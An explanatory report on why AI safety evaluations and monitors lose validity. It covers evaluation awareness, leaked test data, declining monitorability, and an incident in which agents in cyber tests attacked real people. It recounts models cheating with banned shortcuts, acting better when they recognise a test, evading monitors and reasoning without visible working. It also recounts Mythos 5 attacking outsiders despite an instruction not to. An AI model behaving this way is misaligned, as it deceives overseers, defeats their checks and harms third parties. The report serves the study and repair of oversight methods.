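A validation study tests a method on the models available at the time, and its conclusions can stop holding when the models change. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that reading leading models' written reasoning generally, though not perfectly, exposed their misbehaviour. By December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was finding newer models harder to monitor. Some findings become outdated within days. In early November, a researcher who posts as peralice reported that models often keep cheating on a task even when it is obviously a test. Four days later, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) described a newly released model that mostly did not cheat in such cases.

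### Four causes and their signs

| What happens | The sign | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes | A detector flags a different share of ordinary, harmless answers | Measure the error rates again and reset the threshold |
| Test material leaks into training | The model does much better on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty | Replace the questions |
| Scores reach the ceiling | The best models' scores differ by less than the margin of error | Use harder or more recent tasks |
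| The model recognises the test | Its behaviour changes when testers add or remove clues | Measure how large the change is |

A changed model is the easiest of these to check for, because the check only involves running the detector on harmless answers and needs no labelled lies. If the false positive rate has risen from 1 to 5 per cent, the threshold no longer fits the model. But a steady false positive rate doesn't show that the detector still catches as many lies.

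Keeping datasets secret slows leaks, and Canada's institute recommends it for sensitive ones, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

A test of misbehaviour reaches its ceiling when a model never misbehaves. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges at AISI and counted how often each one tried to attack someone who was not part of the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0 per cent. However, Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. The two models look equally safe by this score, but GPT-5.5 might well attack if the obstacles were removed.

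A score can also stop measuring a skill while still looking normal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI checked took banned shortcuts in its cyber tests, at rates of 7.8 to 14.1 per cent over 475 runs per model. An evaluator who counted those runs as passes would credit the models with hacking skills they hadn't shown.

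### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is or may be being tested. Researchers can look for it in the model's written reasoning or internal activity, or ask the model afterwards what the task was for. They can also change a clue in the prompt about whether it is a test and see whether the model behaves differently.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a lower figure from Anthropic's own system card. Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and a judge then scored the evidence of awareness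 from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the awareness to a specific choice the model made.

| Model | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Runs in which its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation (Järviniemi and colleagues) | 2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Answers that identified the test as an alignment evaluation when researchers asked (Järviniemi and colleagues) | 45% |
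| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Cases in which it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI) | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts that scored 6 or more for awareness (cheema) | 43%, against 32–36% for three earlier models |
| GPT-6 Astra | Runs in which its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated (Järviniemi and colleagues) | 89% |

These figures don't form a trend, because they come from different tests and count different things. The two Mythos 5 figures, however, come from the same simulated challenges, and they suggest that a model can recognise a test much more often than its reasoning shows, although the question itself may have made the model suspicious. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found test recognition in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek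 V4 Pro.

Astra's 89 per cent measures simulation awareness. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack more readily than it would in real life, so the test exaggerates the danger. Awareness of being judged can make a test understate the danger, because the model may behave better than usual.

### What good behaviour in a test still shows

Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves at some fixed rate when it doesn't. Write t for the share of test cases in which it suspects a test, and u for the share of real cases in which it does. Then:

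misbehaviour in use / misbehaviour in tests = (1 − u) / (1 − t)

If t is 96 per cent and u is 10 per cent, the model misbehaves 22.5 times as often in real use as in tests, so a rate of 0.5 per cent in tests would become about 11 per cent in use. But if the model suspects a test just as often in real use, it misbehaves equally often in both. A high rate of awareness in tests is therefore hard to interpret without the rate in real use, which developers seldom publish. That rate probably isn't zero, since Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models remark on being in a simulation even in real use.

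Testers also need more transcripts to rule out misbehaviour when a model can suspect it is being tested. To rule out a misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent or more when the model does not suspect a test, they need about 300 clean transcripts if the model never suspects one, and about 7,500 if it does so 96 per cent of the time.

When peralice added a sentence to a prompt telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 7 per cent of runs instead of 34 per cent. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task that nobody had designed as a trap, which is a reason to doubt that its low cheating rate on traps would carry over to real work.

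*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real situations. Surprisingly, all six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its behaviour if the description was correct and worsened it if the description was wrong. This is compatible with peralice's result, because peralice's sentence also revealed what the benchmark measured.

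Hsu and Arnesen could compare only situations that come up in real use, so their results don't show that tests always make models look worse than they are. They could not have made such a comparison for a sabotage attempt that happens once in a million sessions.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, an apparent improvement in its behaviour can be hard to interpret. In the simulated hacking challenges, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The two newer models also recognised the test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

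*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a completed task proves an ability, and bad behaviour in a test is likewise informative. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. They have good reason to, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated while attacking them.

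cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but gives little or no estimate of how much this changed its behaviour, or in which direction. That is fair, because nobody can correct a test result using the 43 per cent alone. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in its *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

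### The warning in May and the measurements in December

In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues of how well people will be able to oversee future models. It draws on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and AISI's own analysis. The study concluded that current oversight depends on features that models happen to have now, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to game tests, and that these features are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. It identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

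AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* states that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems. The experts disagreed about important points, including whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide any meaningful evidence.

Seven months later AISI had measurements related to monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

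One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. Recent models also had more control over what they wrote when researchers told them to leave something out, and in a simulation they evaded a monitor more often than earlier models had.

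These results come from tests that researchers designed to find weaknesses, and they don't show how often models do such things in real use. In the simulation, Mythos 5.2 ran without its usual safeguards and still refused to take part in 64 per cent of runs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

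*Loss of Oversight* had recommended that developers track and report changes in these properties, preserve the means of oversight when they design models, and invest in alternatives. Some of this has happened:

- Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and OpenAI reported a marked decline for Astra.
- OpenAI has started to track the gap between its agents' behaviour in tests and in real use.
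- AISI now measures monitorability when it tests models before release.
- On 12 October the AI Security Institute set out which technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it plans to work with them.

It is hard to say how much of this the warning caused, because *Monitoring Monitorability* shows that OpenAI was already measuring the problem. Most of these steps provide information rather than impose limits.

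### How AISI repaired its own tests

AISI had to suspend some of its own tests in the summer of 2026. It had given agents internet access in its cyber tests because real attackers would have it. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts in all. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the attacks did no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

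AISI published its report a week later and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes AISI promised to make before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of tests, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped. On 1 October AISI announced that it had made the changes and could resume most of its evaluations that week.

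The pause in AISI's highest-risk cyber tests was justified, but it came at a bad time. On 3 September, during the pause, OpenAI released Astra, which it had classed as Critical in cyber security. OpenAI had its own experts' results, but anyone who relied only on AISI's cyber tests would have had less evidence about Astra's cyber risks.

Scores from before and after the pause aren't directly comparable, because a model with less internet access may score lower without being any less capable. AISI could measure the difference by running an older model under the new controls. The restrictions may also make the test less like a real attack, and perhaps easier for a model to recognise as a test.

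AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the moment before the model submitted malicious code to a software maintainer. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and simulated everything that followed. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they answered that an attack would harm real people. Evaluators therefore can't just ask an agent which actions are right instead of testing its behaviour.

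Anthropic also had to repair its method of searching for security incidents. After its models broke into outside systems during cyber tests, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed this set, which contained a fourth incident, only while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The new search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

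Checking a repaired method against known cases is good practice, but four cases are very few. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, which makes them an easier test than incidents it hadn't seen.

### A procedure for people who use a method

1. **Set an expiry date.** The validation should expire when the developer releases a new model, and after six months at the latest. Seven months separated AISI's warning from its finding that some properties had weakened faster than expected, so a yearly review would be too slow. When the date arrives, the user should test the method on fresh cases from the current model and on an older model, to separate changes in the model from changes in the test.

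2. **Name the events that force an earlier re-test.** These should include further training of the model, new tools for an agent, a leak of test questions, scores close to the limit, and a sharp rise in evaluation awareness. A published flaw in the method should also count, as should any incident that the method ought to have caught. For a company under the EU's Code, a better method elsewhere is another such event, because the old one may no longer be "state of the art".

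3. **Keep a second method of a different kind.** Reading a model's reasoning and asking it questions can both fail if the model controls what it writes. A log of the agent's actions doesn't depend on the model's account of them, and a probe can add evidence from inside the model, despite its mixed record. The user should run both methods routinely and investigate when they disagree, instead of waiting for one to fail.

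4. **State in advance what would cause withdrawal.** Take the earlier example of a deception probe that triggers a measure costing 10, where the highest tolerable false positive rate was 6.6 per cent. The developer could commit to stop using the probe for that purpose if it flags 20 or more of 300 fresh, honest transcripts. It could still use the probe to choose transcripts for a person to read.

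Companies often don't say which evaluation results would change their decisions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but objected that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result would have crossed it. Evaluators could prevent this by following advice from France's institute for AI evaluation to establish, before testing, which results would change the next step.

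The plan should also cover past decisions that relied on the method. If a developer withdraws a deception probe, it should list the releases that depended on the probe's results and check those models again by other means, starting with the ones customers still use.
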